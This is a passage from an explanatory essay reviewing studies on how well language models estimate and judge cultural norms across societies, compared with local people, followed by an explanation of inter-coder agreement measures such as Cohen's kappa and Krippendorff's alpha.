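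Surveys about norms avoid that problem. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' estimates of what Americans find appropriate with Americans' own ratings. The models' errors correlated with one another at .29 to .60. On a scale from 0 to 9, Americans rated the appropriateness of reading in church at 6.4 on average, but the estimates from GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 2.4 to 4.9. The researchers suggest that people pictured hymns and scripture, whereas the models' answers fit someone reading privately during the service.

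A second model could easily confirm this misreading. If GPT-4.5 wrote that people in America should not read in church, Claude Sonnet 4 would probably agree. GPT-5 might not, because it erred in the other direction and put the rating at about 8. Correlations of .29 to .60 are low enough that another model could sometimes help.

All four models also overestimated the appropriateness of kissing at the movies, by 1.5 to 3 points. Strimling and colleagues think fiction may show more kissing in cinemas than real audiences are comfortable with. If so, any of the four models could approve a mistaken norm extracted from a romantic comedy, because it would have learned from the same kind of fiction.

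### Training a model to check itself

Training can improve poor self-checking in language models. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models only to judge whether their own solutions to mathematics problems were correct. The models' accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3% for the smallest, from 59.8% to 65.7% for the middle one, and from 64.5% to 69.5% for the largest. Training them to solve problems instead barely changed the smallest model's judgment and made the middle one's worse. Training the models to check solutions also made them better at solving problems.

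The method needs an answer key. A program compared each solution with a reference answer and rewarded the model for judging the solution correctly. For the norms of Nepali patients, somebody would have to build the key by talking to Nepali patients, the work that a self-check is supposed to save. A key for some norms might still help with others, but Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics. They also discarded problems that the model had got wrong in every attempt, because these provided little training signal. Applied to norms, this filter would remove the ones that the model always misreads.

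Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that two numbers are the factors of a third, even if they couldn't have found the factors themselves. Lu and colleagues found that checking brought the largest gains on mathematical and logical problems, and noted that checking a recalled fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it. Checking a claim about Indian hosts likewise requires knowing what those hosts expect, and a model without that knowledge can't find the error by calculation.

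### What models know about 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) measured how much of this knowledge models have. The standard was a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who answered in local languages in 2023 and 2024. The survey combined 15 behaviours, such as eating, arguing and flirting, with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. People rated how appropriate each scenario was on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

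The researchers prompted GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that people from each society would give. They repeated every question five times and averaged the answers. They explored GPT-5's results, then registered two predictions before testing the other three models. Both predictions held for all three.

The first prediction was that the models would make societies look too similar. For each scenario, the researchers compared the spread of the models' 90 estimates with that of the 90 survey averages. The models' spread was only 43% to 49% as large. Some of the survey's spread comes from the limited number of respondents in each society, but correcting for this raised the figures only to 47–54%.

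The models mostly failed to put the societies in the right order by how strongly people disapproved of a behaviour. Shrinking the differences between societies would not by itself cause this, because a model could halve every difference and still get the order right. Averaged over the scenarios, the correlation across societies between the models' estimates and the survey averages was between .23 and .33, or between .26 and .40 after correcting for noise in both sets of numbers.

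Results varied greatly with the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The other models did well and badly on nearly the same behaviours. The second prediction, that models would do better on scenarios whose critics call the behaviour vulgar, also held. This may be because people write more openly about cultural differences in kissing than about differences in when to talk, but with only 15 behaviours that is a guess. It does fit the worry about extraction, since outsiders most need a list of the unwritten rules.

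Estimates were more accurate for more developed societies, but those societies also had less unusual norms and made sharper distinctions between scenarios, and both features made estimation easier. Adjusting for these two features removed most of the pattern, and in some models all of it, so the pattern is weaker evidence of a Western bias than it seems.

In 16 societies, prompting in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by .04 to .12, and made the estimated differences larger, though still smaller than those in the survey. The larger differences were not always more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6's differences grew from 41% to 82% of their surveyed size, while its correlation rose only from .24 to .29.

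Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a clear example, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. A slope of 1 would mean that a model fully reproduced the differences between the two countries, and a slope of 0 that it reproduced none. The models' slopes ranged from −.02 to .10 in English and from −.19 to .06 in Arabic. These models would be almost useless for checking whether a program had assigned an Algerian norm to Saudis.

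The researchers also left out the society's name. Three of the four models then gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was closest and the United States second. But these ratings were not especially close to what Americans in the survey had said. Fung and colleagues' question about correctness doesn't include a society's name either. If the candidate norm doesn't include one, a model may judge the norm against its own picture of America.

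The models also had difficulty judging changes over time. A survey about twenty years before had covered 26 of the societies. Guessing that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right for 56% of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65%, but the other three models scored below 56%. A self-check may therefore pass a norm that people have since abandoned.

The survey is an imperfect standard because it used convenience samples, in which an average of 70% of respondents were students, so it does not represent whole countries. The sampling is unlikely to explain the poor correlations, though. The averages for students alone were almost identical to those for everyone, and prompting GPT-5 about students raised its correlation only from .28 to .30. The survey also reproduced much of the pattern that representative surveys find for belief in God and other values.

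It is less certain that the models lack the knowledge. They may have learned more about these societies than the prompts brought out, or they may be bad at turning what they know into numbers. Eriksson and colleagues say their results cannot separate these explanations. Asking directly how appropriate a behaviour is, or using a scale from 0 to 100, did not remove the problem. A self-check cannot use knowledge that prompting doesn't bring out, even if the model has it.

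More recent models may do better. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 to help prepare the paper but did not test them on the survey. Of the models they tested, GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-5, though the comparison is not quite fair because only GPT-5 reasoned before answering.

### Beating nearly every American

The US study seems to point the other way. Strimling and colleagues had 555 Americans each rate 50 of 555 everyday scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. The models estimated the average rating for every scenario. GPT-4.5 was closer to the averages than any participant. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer than 99.5% of participants, GPT-5 than 99.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 98.0%.

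However, the participants gave their own ratings, while the models predicted the mean. Suppose half of the people rate a scenario 3 and the other half rate it 7. The mean is 5, so every participant is 2 points away from it. A model that guesses 5.7 is closer than any of them, even if they all knew exactly how opinion was divided. As with the landlords and the unmarried couples, people's own opinions are a poor measure of what they know about other people's opinions.

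Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison, arguing that people who rate appropriateness mainly report a standard they believe others share, not a private taste. That is plausible for fighting in church but less so for chewing gum on a date. A fairer comparison would ask people to predict the average too, which the researchers recommend for future work.

Even so, the models' estimates were accurate, accounting for 82% to 91% of the variation in Americans' average ratings. This is consistent with the 90-society study, which also found that models do well within a society. Across the 150 scenarios in a typical society, their estimates correlated with the survey at .83 to .87.

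| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, for one scenario | Respondents whom the model beat, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .86 | .27 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | .83 | .24 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .83 | .23 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .87 | .33 | 58% |

Both results can be true because ratings vary far more between behaviours than between societies. Almost everyone approves of eating in a park more than of shouting in a library. Suppose people in one society rate these behaviours 2.0 and −1.5, and people in another rate them 1.4 and −0.9. A model that answers 1.7 and −1.2 for both societies is off by only 0.3 each time. It ranks the behaviours correctly in each society, but its answers contain no information about how the two societies differ.

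The United States may also be an unusually easy case because so much of the models' training text is American. In the 90-society study, people again gave their own ratings while the models predicted averages, but the models beat only 46% to 82% of respondents in a typical society, and 2% to 17% in the society where each model did worst. The comparison with the US study is rough because the scenarios and most of the models were different. The models also exaggerated the contrasts between scenarios and tended to rate behaviour as less acceptable than people did, so some of their errors come from misusing the rating scale.

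Norms that hold nearly everywhere are therefore the easiest for a model to check and the least useful on a list of cultural norms. A model can safely guess, for most countries, that hosts should offer guests food. The sentence from *Outsourced* is supposed to capture how India differs from America, and the models were worst at estimating differences between societies.

### Whom a norm binds

*SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify which people a norm applies to. It includes 2,348 norms from 49 countries and 975 classed as universal, such as the prohibition of torture. The researchers kept a norm only if at least two of three annotators agreed on whether it was universal or culture-specific, and the annotators for culture-specific norms knew the culture at first hand. This removed 1,022 of the 4,345 candidates. Typical borderline cases included hospitality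 customs, because they often give a local form to a value that people hold almost everywhere. The test may therefore leave out many norms like the one about Indian hosts.

The researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The kind of error depended on how they asked the question. When a model had to label a norm as universal or specific, it usually erred by treating a universal norm as belonging to one culture. GPT-4.1 did this with 70.0% of the universal norms, and Llama 4 Scout with 0.2%. When the researchers instead went through possible countries one at a time, asking whether the norm was specifically tied to each, Llama 4 Scout answered yes for at least one wrong country on 32% of the culture-specific norms, despite its nearly perfect score on the first task.

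The country-by-country question resembles a self-check, and models often answered it wrongly for the norm's actual country too. GPT-5.4 answered "no" for that country 55% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 57% of the time. This is partly because the question required that most other cultures would not share the norm, so a model could reasonably answer "no" if people in many countries have the same expectation. A "yes" for a neighbouring country counted as an error, but the neighbours may well share the norm. These rates are therefore better evidence that the wording changes the models' answers than of how often the models lacked knowledge.

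In a behavioural test, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements with the wrong scope, and each model assessed whether they were accurate. A response counted as harmful if it accepted the false claim or replaced it with another false one. The share of harmful responses ranged from 29.0% for o3-mini to 51.2% for DeepSeek-V3, excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which often refused the task. The models usually noticed when a statement presented one culture's norm as universal, failing in 4% to 17% of cases. When a statement attributed a norm to another country in the same region, they failed in 44% to 71% of cases. Accuracy at labelling norms as universal or specific did not predict how well a model did on this test.

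GPT-5.5 also scored the responses, so the same model wrote the errors and judged whether each response had caught them. On 200 responses, its scores matched human annotators' 87% of the time. Liang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok-3 score a larger sample, and the ranking of the models barely changed. But all three judges had a description of the supposed error to work from. A statement might attribute a Kenyan norm to Tanzania when Tanzanians in fact share that norm. A model that called the statement accurate would then be right, but the judges had instructions to mark its answer wrong.

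## Do model judges notice what local people notice?

The tests described so far compared models with answer keys and survey averages. A more direct test gives a model judge and a local person the same material and compares the problems each one flags. In most of these studies the judge rates another model's output, so bias towards its own output matters less than whether it has a local reader's knowledge.

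### Pictures of home

Researchers often check AI-generated pictures of other cultures with methods that need no local knowledge. A program may measure how closely a picture resembles reference images or classify the skin tones in it, or anonymous crowd workers may rate it on a short scale. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to study what these methods miss. Each participant wrote prompts about familiar places and events, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. Participants first commented individually on the pictures generated from these prompts, then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined.

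Some objections concerned plain errors of fact, such as the image generator's failure to draw the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure, correctly. Most of the others required more knowledge. A Sri Lankan participant noticed that none of the pictures showed a post office, a railway station or a beach, although "we are an island". A Pakistani participant thought that the long dresses and hijabs in one picture looked Arab. The same participant explained that women go to the Press Club to protest, but another picture showed women there wearing jewellery and "looking like they are here for a picnic". Other objections concerned what a picture implied. Every man in one set had a beard, which participants took as a Western stereotype of Pakistan.

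A viewer can see the mistake in the picture of women in jewellery outside a building only by knowing what people do there, because nothing shown is physically wrong. Qadri and colleagues therefore call for *thick evaluation*, named after thick description, in which the people depicted help to decide what counts as a good picture. Errors can be divided similarly into thin errors, which are wrong facts that anyone can look up, and thick errors, which concern meaning, connotation or fit and take local knowledge to notice.

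Participants could not always put that knowledge into words. Some could say only that "there's a vibe", which would be hard to turn into instructions for a model. Their knowledge also had limits. One Pakistani participant described ten days of celebrations and egg-breaking contests for the Nauroz holiday in Skardu, while another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi.

Qadri and colleagues did not score the same pictures with the standard methods, so their study shows what people look for but not how much of it a model would miss.

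### Two people and two models mark the same text

*JuICE* (2026) makes that comparison for text, using 1,050 answers that three models wrote to requests for stories, ideas and practical advice. The requests concerned the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, and the answers were in English or the country's main language. Two native speakers independently read each answer, highlighted anything that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. The 44 speakers who took part had each spent at least half their life in the relevant country. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same task.

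The second annotator then reviewed each error the first had marked, and both reviewed each error a model had marked. An error entered the dataset only if all its reviewers accepted it, which left 7,470 errors, about seven per answer.

Another model sorted these errors into "thin" and "thick" categories adapted from Qadri and colleagues. Thin errors here include wrong facts and mistakes in spelling and grammar, and thick errors include an unsuitable tone. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found, 39.1% of those Gemini 3 Pro found and 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found. The sorting is rough, since even two people agreed only moderately on the categories.

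The models usually marked more errors of every kind than people did, so these percentages do not mean that people found more thick errors in total. People marked an average of 2.9 errors per Bengali answer, while GPT-5.1 marked 6.6 and Gemini 3 Pro marked 9.5. People marked more errors than both models only in the American answers. Multiplying the number of errors by the share that reviewers accepted and the share that were thick suggests that Gemini 3 Pro found at least as many thick errors as people did.

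Reviewers judged most of the models' additional errors to be real. Depending on the country and language, they accepted 84% to 93% of the errors that models marked, but only 64% to 87% of those that the other annotator marked. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of error, because a spelling mistake is easier to confirm than an unfortunate connotation. Reviewers also saw a finished explanation for each error, and a fluent explanation can be persuasive. Still, the models marked many errors that two local readers had missed but then recognised.

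### What the judges missed

The researchers then used the confirmed errors to test ten models, most of them newer. Each judge read an answer and marked the errors in it, and a mark counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with a confirmed error. *Precision* is the share of a judge's marks that were correct, and *recall* is the share of confirmed errors that it found. F1 combines the two:

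F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 of 0.51 (precision 0.46, recall 0.55), followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.44. Gemini's precision probably makes it look worse than it is, because the dataset leaves out real errors that nobody marked the first time, and a judge that finds one loses precision.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had also helped to create the answer key, which may favour related models. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only the errors that people had found. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, at 0.48, so every judge missed more than half of the errors that local readers had noticed. The highest F1 fell to 0.26, but this figure is less useful because judges now lost precision for finding confirmed errors that only the models had marked.

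Recall also depended on the kind of error. The table gives the range for the six best judges on the full dataset.

| Kind of error | Example | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | An Indonesian university offers a degree that it does not have | 38–69% |
| Wrong boundaries | Indonesians expect modest dress "only" at religious sites | 28–47% |
| Wrong connotation | The scent of jasmine suggests peace in Indonesia, where people associate it with death and spirits | 25–55% |
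| Something essential missing | A football fan in a Seoul sports bar drinks soda, where beer is the norm | 19–31% |

The ranges overlap, and the difference between thin and thick errors is smaller across a wider set of 14 models, whose average recall was 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors, depending on the country and language. Judges scored lowest on the American answers and highest on the Bengali ones, probably because thick errors were common in the American answers and language mistakes were common in the Bengali ones. A low score for a country therefore does not mean that judges know little about it. Models built for Korea or South-East Asia did no better than the best general ones.

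In a second test, the judge only had to say whether a particular sentence contained an error, with the rest of the answer as context. This is closer to the self-check in Fung and colleagues' program, which also takes one sentence at a time. Of the sentences Claude Opus 4.7 called wrong, 77% did contain errors, but it found only 24% of the sentences with errors. Its overall accuracy was still 85% because most sentences had no errors. If most of the norms being checked this way are correct, a judge can have high accuracy and still miss most of the misreadings.

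It is harder to say how well a person would have done, because *JuICE* does not report how many of one annotator's errors the other found independently. The figure might not be much above 48%. The annotators were mostly young and recruited largely through universities. Eight of the ten Koreans were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. A model judge may have missed errors that these annotators noticed, and all of them may have missed errors that a grandmother in rural Bangladesh would have seen.

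### Telling the judge what to look for

A judge might miss thick errors because it does not know the culture, or because the instruction to find "cultural or linguistic errors" does not lead it to look for them. *JuICE* tested this by giving Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, definitions of the error categories and some marked examples. Recall rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 points for thin ones, but precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. When all the examples were of thin errors, recall fell for four of the five thick categories.

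The gains were larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found 12 percentage points more of the thick cultural errors and almost 10 points more of the wrong facts, though its F1 fell slightly. Each prompt was run only once, but the result suggests that the original instruction left some of the model's knowledge unused. For a list of norms, a prompt that asks separately about group, scope and meaning may therefore work better than one that asks whether the norm is correct. But somebody would have to deal with the additional false alarms, and defining "connotation" in a prompt does not supply local knowledge, such as what jasmine means in Java.

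### Statements that pass a check and still sound wrong

*JuICE* tested whether written evidence could supply the missing knowledge. A model extracted the cultural claims in each answer and compared them with Wikipedia articles or Google search results. Counting every unsupported claim as an error gave an F1 of 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google, lower than any of the ten judges had scored without searching. Many ordinary practices were missing from Wikipedia, so the method wrongly flagged too many claims. Google results supported most claims, including many that were out of place.

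One answer described a funeral using *han*, a Korean word for a collective feeling of grief and sorrow. The search confirmed the definition, but Korean readers objected because *han* is a diffuse, historical feeling that extends far beyond mourning for the dead. A norm can be wrong in the same way if every word in it has support but the whole gives a false impression of when or why people act.

Comparing answers with written norms had a similar weakness. The researchers had based the questions for 210 answers on norms from CultureBank, a collection drawn from online communities. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 98 of these answers consistent with the norm, but those 98 still contained an average of 6.1 confirmed errors each, compared with 8.6 in the others. One answer passed because it fitted the norm that Korean garlic bread is often sweet. It stated that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black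 garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream, but the Korean annotators did not recognise these as real desserts.

The figure of 6.1 includes grammar mistakes and other errors that the norm check was not meant to find, so it is not the check's failure rate. The annotators could also be wrong about what every bakery in Korea sells. Still, the case shows that a judge can correctly confirm the one norm it has been given and overlook a doubtful claim in the same sentence.

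### Five communities and five judges

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared community members' and model judges' overall scores for illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Seven models wrote the 199 stories, which were set in five African communities: Hausa in northern Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo in Kenya, AmaXhosa in South Africa and Xichangana in Mozambique. Nineteen members of these communities, whom the researchers call culture representatives, scored stories about their own community from 0 to 100. Five model judges, including GPT-5.5, used the same scale but received no examples of how the community had scored other stories.

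| Community | Representatives | Their average score | Judges' averages compared with theirs | Correlation with their scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 65.6 | 6 lower to 6 higher | .82–.89 |
| Hausa | 3 | 57.4 | 1 to 7 higher | .67–.80 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 76.2 | 2 to 16 lower | .50–.64 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 24.5 | 36 to 45 higher | .39–.51 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 62.8 | 1 lower to 15 higher | .26–.40 |

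The correlation measures whether a judge puts the stories in the same order as the representatives, and the difference in averages measures whether it is too generous or too harsh. The two measures can disagree. GPT-5.5's average for the AmaXhosa stories was the same as the representatives', but its correlation with them was only .28, so checking the average alone would have made it look perfectly calibrated.

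All five judges rated the Xichangana stories far higher than local people did. Their averages were within 9 points of one another, compared with 12 points for the Luo stories, where they were much closer to local opinion. Using agreement between judges as a sign of accuracy would therefore have made the Xichangana ratings look more reliable than the Luo ratings. For the AmaXhosa stories, the averages were 16 points apart, so the disagreement would have given some warning.

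In group discussions, the Xichangana representatives explained their low scores. The stories were in fluent Portuguese but used constructions typical of Brazil. One character wore a hat to a hospital consultation, which is disrespectful in their community. People in several communities also complained that some stories had no obvious errors but lacked anything local. An AmaXhosa representative described one as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Checking a dictionary might have caught other errors, such as a story in which *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, was something to eat.

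The correlations are less certain than the differences in averages. The AmaXhosa figures rest on two representatives and 40 stories. None of the five correlations was statistically significant after a strict correction for 25 comparisons, but that doesn't prove the judges couldn't rank these stories. The Xichangana representatives gave nearly all the stories low scores and often disagreed about which were slightly better, so there was little for a judge to rank. Those disagreements are much too small to explain a gap of about 40 points.

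Ochieng and colleagues also compared the passages that people and judges picked out as culturally fitting. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, repeated runs of the judge agreed more closely (.78) than two representatives did (.42), but agreement between judges and representatives was only .22, even when partly overlapping passages counted as matches. The judges tended to mark longer passages, which lowers this figure. When only the type of detail had to match, such as food or forms of address, agreement rose to .46.

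### Fluent Igbo, doubtful knowledge

A model judge may also rate an answer's content too highly because the answer is well written. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, scored language and content separately. They wrote 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria, and native speakers checked them. One question is about what a family understands when a kola nut breaks into exactly five parts. Eight models explained their answers to 59 of the questions in a few sentences, in English and in Igbo. A native Igbo-speaking linguist scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for cultural accuracy, cultural depth, language quality and fit to the situation. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, scored the seven other models' explanations.

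The judge and the linguist agreed closely on language quality, with a weighted kappa of .83. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge and the linguist agreed much less on accuracy (.11), depth (.10) and fit (.26). The judge's average accuracy score was 0.57, while the linguist's was 0.05. For fit, the judge ranked the explanations in nearly the same order as the linguist but scored them 0.8 points higher on average.

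The linguist gave every explanation the same score for accuracy and depth, so the low figures for the two are really one result. The average was 0.05, which means at least 94% of the explanations must have received a zero. A judge that gave zero to everything would have matched the linguist at least 94% of the time, while Gemini matched on 60%. Kappa is also hard to interpret when one rater's scores hardly vary. The linguist had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, and a second linguist might have been more generous. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that with a single rater they cannot separate the judge's failures from that person's biases.

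Given the same questions in multiple-choice form, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the correct option 97% of the time, but only 26% of its own explanations were fully correct. For GPT-4o mini the figures were 87% and 2%. The linguist's strictness may explain part of the gap, and some wrong options were easy to reject. For a proverb about sharing resources with the extended family before the nuclear family, one wrong option had resources divided into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism", which few people would expect of a traditional proverb. Recognising a correct statement among such alternatives takes much less knowledge than writing one or noticing that an explanation is false.

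### When the norm is written down

Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, found much better agreement between a model judge and people. Ten models decided whether behaviour in a described situation was acceptable and explained their answers. GPT-5 then scored the explanations on four qualities, partly inspired by Qadri and colleagues' categories. Three trained annotators rated 400 of the responses using the same instructions, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at .72 to .81.

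The highest correlation, .81, was for connotation, where the *JuICE* judges missed many errors. The difference may be that Vo and Koyejo's judge did not need prior knowledge of a symbol's meaning, because it compared each explanation with a description of the symbol in the dataset. The other qualities also had a written reference, such as the norm that an explanation should contain. Scoring against these references is more like marking an exam with an answer key than reading as a local person would.

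The human ratings have the same limit. One of the four datasets alone covers 145 countries, so three annotators could not have had local knowledge of most of the cultures. Their agreement with GPT-5 shows that both applied the written norms similarly, but it doesn't show that the norms were right. Distinctions between subgroups were the most common source of strong disagreement between the judge and the annotators, accounting for 38% of the 78 cases.

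A written reference seems to help model judges when it contains the norm that matters, and someone has to know which norm that is. The contrast over connotation and the Igbo multiple-choice results support a simpler pattern, in which judges do well when the norm is written down for them and badly when they must supply it. Two other results don't fit that pattern. The judges had no list of Luo norms but still ranked the Luo stories much as Luo readers did, perhaps because the judges already had enough information about Luo life or because the weaker stories had obvious faults. In *JuICE*, searches made written evidence available, but the results got worse.

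The studies also differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Matching a score is easier than finding the exact words that are wrong, and each study used different judges, texts and raters. A proper test would have the same judge score the same texts with and without the relevant norm, and compare both sets with local people's scores. Uzor and colleagues do not publish their judge's prompt, so it isn't clear whether their judge was given the norm.

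The distinction matters for extracted norms in any case, because the candidate norm is itself in doubt and a self-check has no other written norm to rely on.

### From stories to lists of norms

None of these comparisons used lists of norms, so their error rates do not carry over directly to such lists. A story can go wrong by combining details that are each correct, such as a real festival and real clothes that people would never wear to it. A single sentence about politeness has fewer details to combine and gives a reader less to notice. Qadri and colleagues' participants could see that the women at the Press Club were dressed for the wrong occasion, but they might not have objected to the sentence "Women in Pakistan wear jewellery".

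However, some of the errors are close to misreadings of norms. The claim that Indonesians expect modest dress only at religious sites gets the scope of a real norm wrong, because people also expect it in malls and markets. The judges found fewer than half of the errors in that category. They did worst when something essential was missing, which is also the hardest kind of error to spot in a list.

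The results also suggest that a judge's rejections are more reliable than its approvals. People agreed with most of the errors that models marked in *JuICE*, so a norm that a judge rejects deserves a second look. A norm that it accepts may still be wrong, because judges miss many errors. This applies when a judge is asked to find and explain errors, but not to every filter. In Pujari and Goldwasser's study, most of the descriptions that self-verification rejected were good.

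Local people might notice more if a list described concrete scenes. The sentence about Indian hosts, for example, could become a short scene in which a visitor refuses tea and the host brings it anyway. A reader in Lucknow might then object, without having to state the rule first, that the host asked too few times or that a daughter-in-law would have brought the tray.

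## What does agreement between coders prove?

Projects that use human annotators usually defend their labels with an agreement figure, which measures how often annotators gave the same answers about the same items. The practice comes from content analysis, in which researchers sort material such as newspaper articles and broadcasts into categories and count the results. The figure measures only reliability, though readers can easily mistake a high one for evidence that the labels are true.

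### How coding works

Coding a text means attaching labels, or codes, to parts of it. A codebook lists the codes with definitions and examples. A codebook for candidate norms might contain only "accept" and "reject", with a rule for choosing between them.

Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025) coded interviews with twenty researchers for *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*. Three coders each read two interviews, labelled what seemed important and drafted a codebook. They merged their drafts, tested the result on two more interviews, revised it and divided the interviews among themselves. They met regularly to discuss the codes, and the two lead authors reread every transcript, consulting each other when unsure.

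In reconciliation, coders discuss their differences until everyone accepts a label. This can improve the labels, but the coders will then agree whether or not the codebook is clear. Klaus Krippendorff, a leading theorist of content analysis, therefore requires coders to work from the same written instructions without talking to one another. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, he warns that choosing close acquaintances as coders, or settling doubts by consensus, produces deceptively high agreement.

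Researchers can still reconcile their labels if they measure agreement first. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about harms from AI, two annotators judged samples independently. The researchers calculated agreement from these first judgments, and the annotators then settled their differences to produce reference labels for testing a model.

### Correcting for luck

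Suppose two outsiders judge 100 candidate norms about a community they know mainly from films. Both accept 70 norms and both reject 20. On the remaining 10, each accepts five that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of the norms, but two people who accept most norms will often agree by chance.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the expected share if each coder kept the same acceptance rate but answered at random. Each outsider accepts 75 norms and rejects 25, so pₑ = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

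Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 10%. Dₑ is the chance that two answers drawn at random from all the coders' answers would differ. The outsiders gave 150 acceptances and 50 rejections, so Dₑ = 2 × 150 × 50 / (200 × 199) = 0.377, and alpha is also 0.73. Correcting for chance can lower the score a lot. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers agree on six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095. Of their 20 answers, 14 are the same value, so most of the agreement could be luck.

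Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing answers and ordered scales. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five people rate 40 newspaper articles by whether a political challenger came across as a sure loser, a likely winner or something in between. Alpha was 0.76 when small disagreements counted less than large ones, and 0.48 when all disagreements counted equally.

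One objection to kappa is that it calculates chance agreement from how often each coder accepts a norm. If one outsider had accepted all ten disputed norms, that person would be the more lenient of the two, but kappa would rise slightly, from 0.733 to 0.737, while alpha would not change.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The usual labels for agreement scores come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) lists 0.41–0.60 as moderate, 0.61–0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis recommends at least 0.80 for data that people will rely on and at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The outsiders' 0.73 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but good enough only for tentative conclusions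 by Krippendorff's standard.

Researchers can't tell from either convention how many wrong labels to expect. In the newspaper example, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a 1% chance that the true alpha was below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80, so whether the data were good enough depended almost entirely on the minimum chosen.

### Errors that coders share

Now suppose that community members review the 70 norms that both outsiders accepted and reject 25 of them, leaving 45, or 64%. Even if the members agreed with all 20 of the outsiders' joint rejections, kappa between the outsiders' joint verdicts and the members' verdicts would be just 0.44.

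Two outsiders who rarely disagree can still often be wrong if they make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent and equally common, an error rate of about 5.3% each would produce the observed 10% disagreement (2 × 0.053 × 0.947 = 0.10). Both would then be wrong about fewer than 1 in 100 norms (0.053² = 0.003). The members found 25 such errors. If the members are right, which is a separate question, nearly all of these errors must come from something the outsiders have in common, such as the films they have seen.

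High agreement between coders limits how much random error their labels can contain, such as errors from lapses of attention or from one coder's own reading of the codebook. Any number of labels could still be wrong if the coders make the same mistakes.

Krippendorff calls agreement between independent coders *replicability* and agreement with a trusted standard *accuracy*. He recommends measuring replicability because trusted standards are rarely available.

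One of his conditions is that coders' qualifications be common enough that others could replace them and repeat the coding elsewhere. This is awkward for norms, because graduate students at an American university meet the condition better than grandmothers in Lucknow do, but the grandmothers are more likely to spot a misreading. A project could recruit several interchangeable members of the community, if it could find them.

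### When nearly every norm passes

Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most items, if they accept almost everything. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a collection of medical questions and answers in Bangla, had two raters who each approved 95.0% of the items and agreed on 90.4% of them. Two people approving 95% at random would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, so kappa was −0.011, slightly worse than chance.

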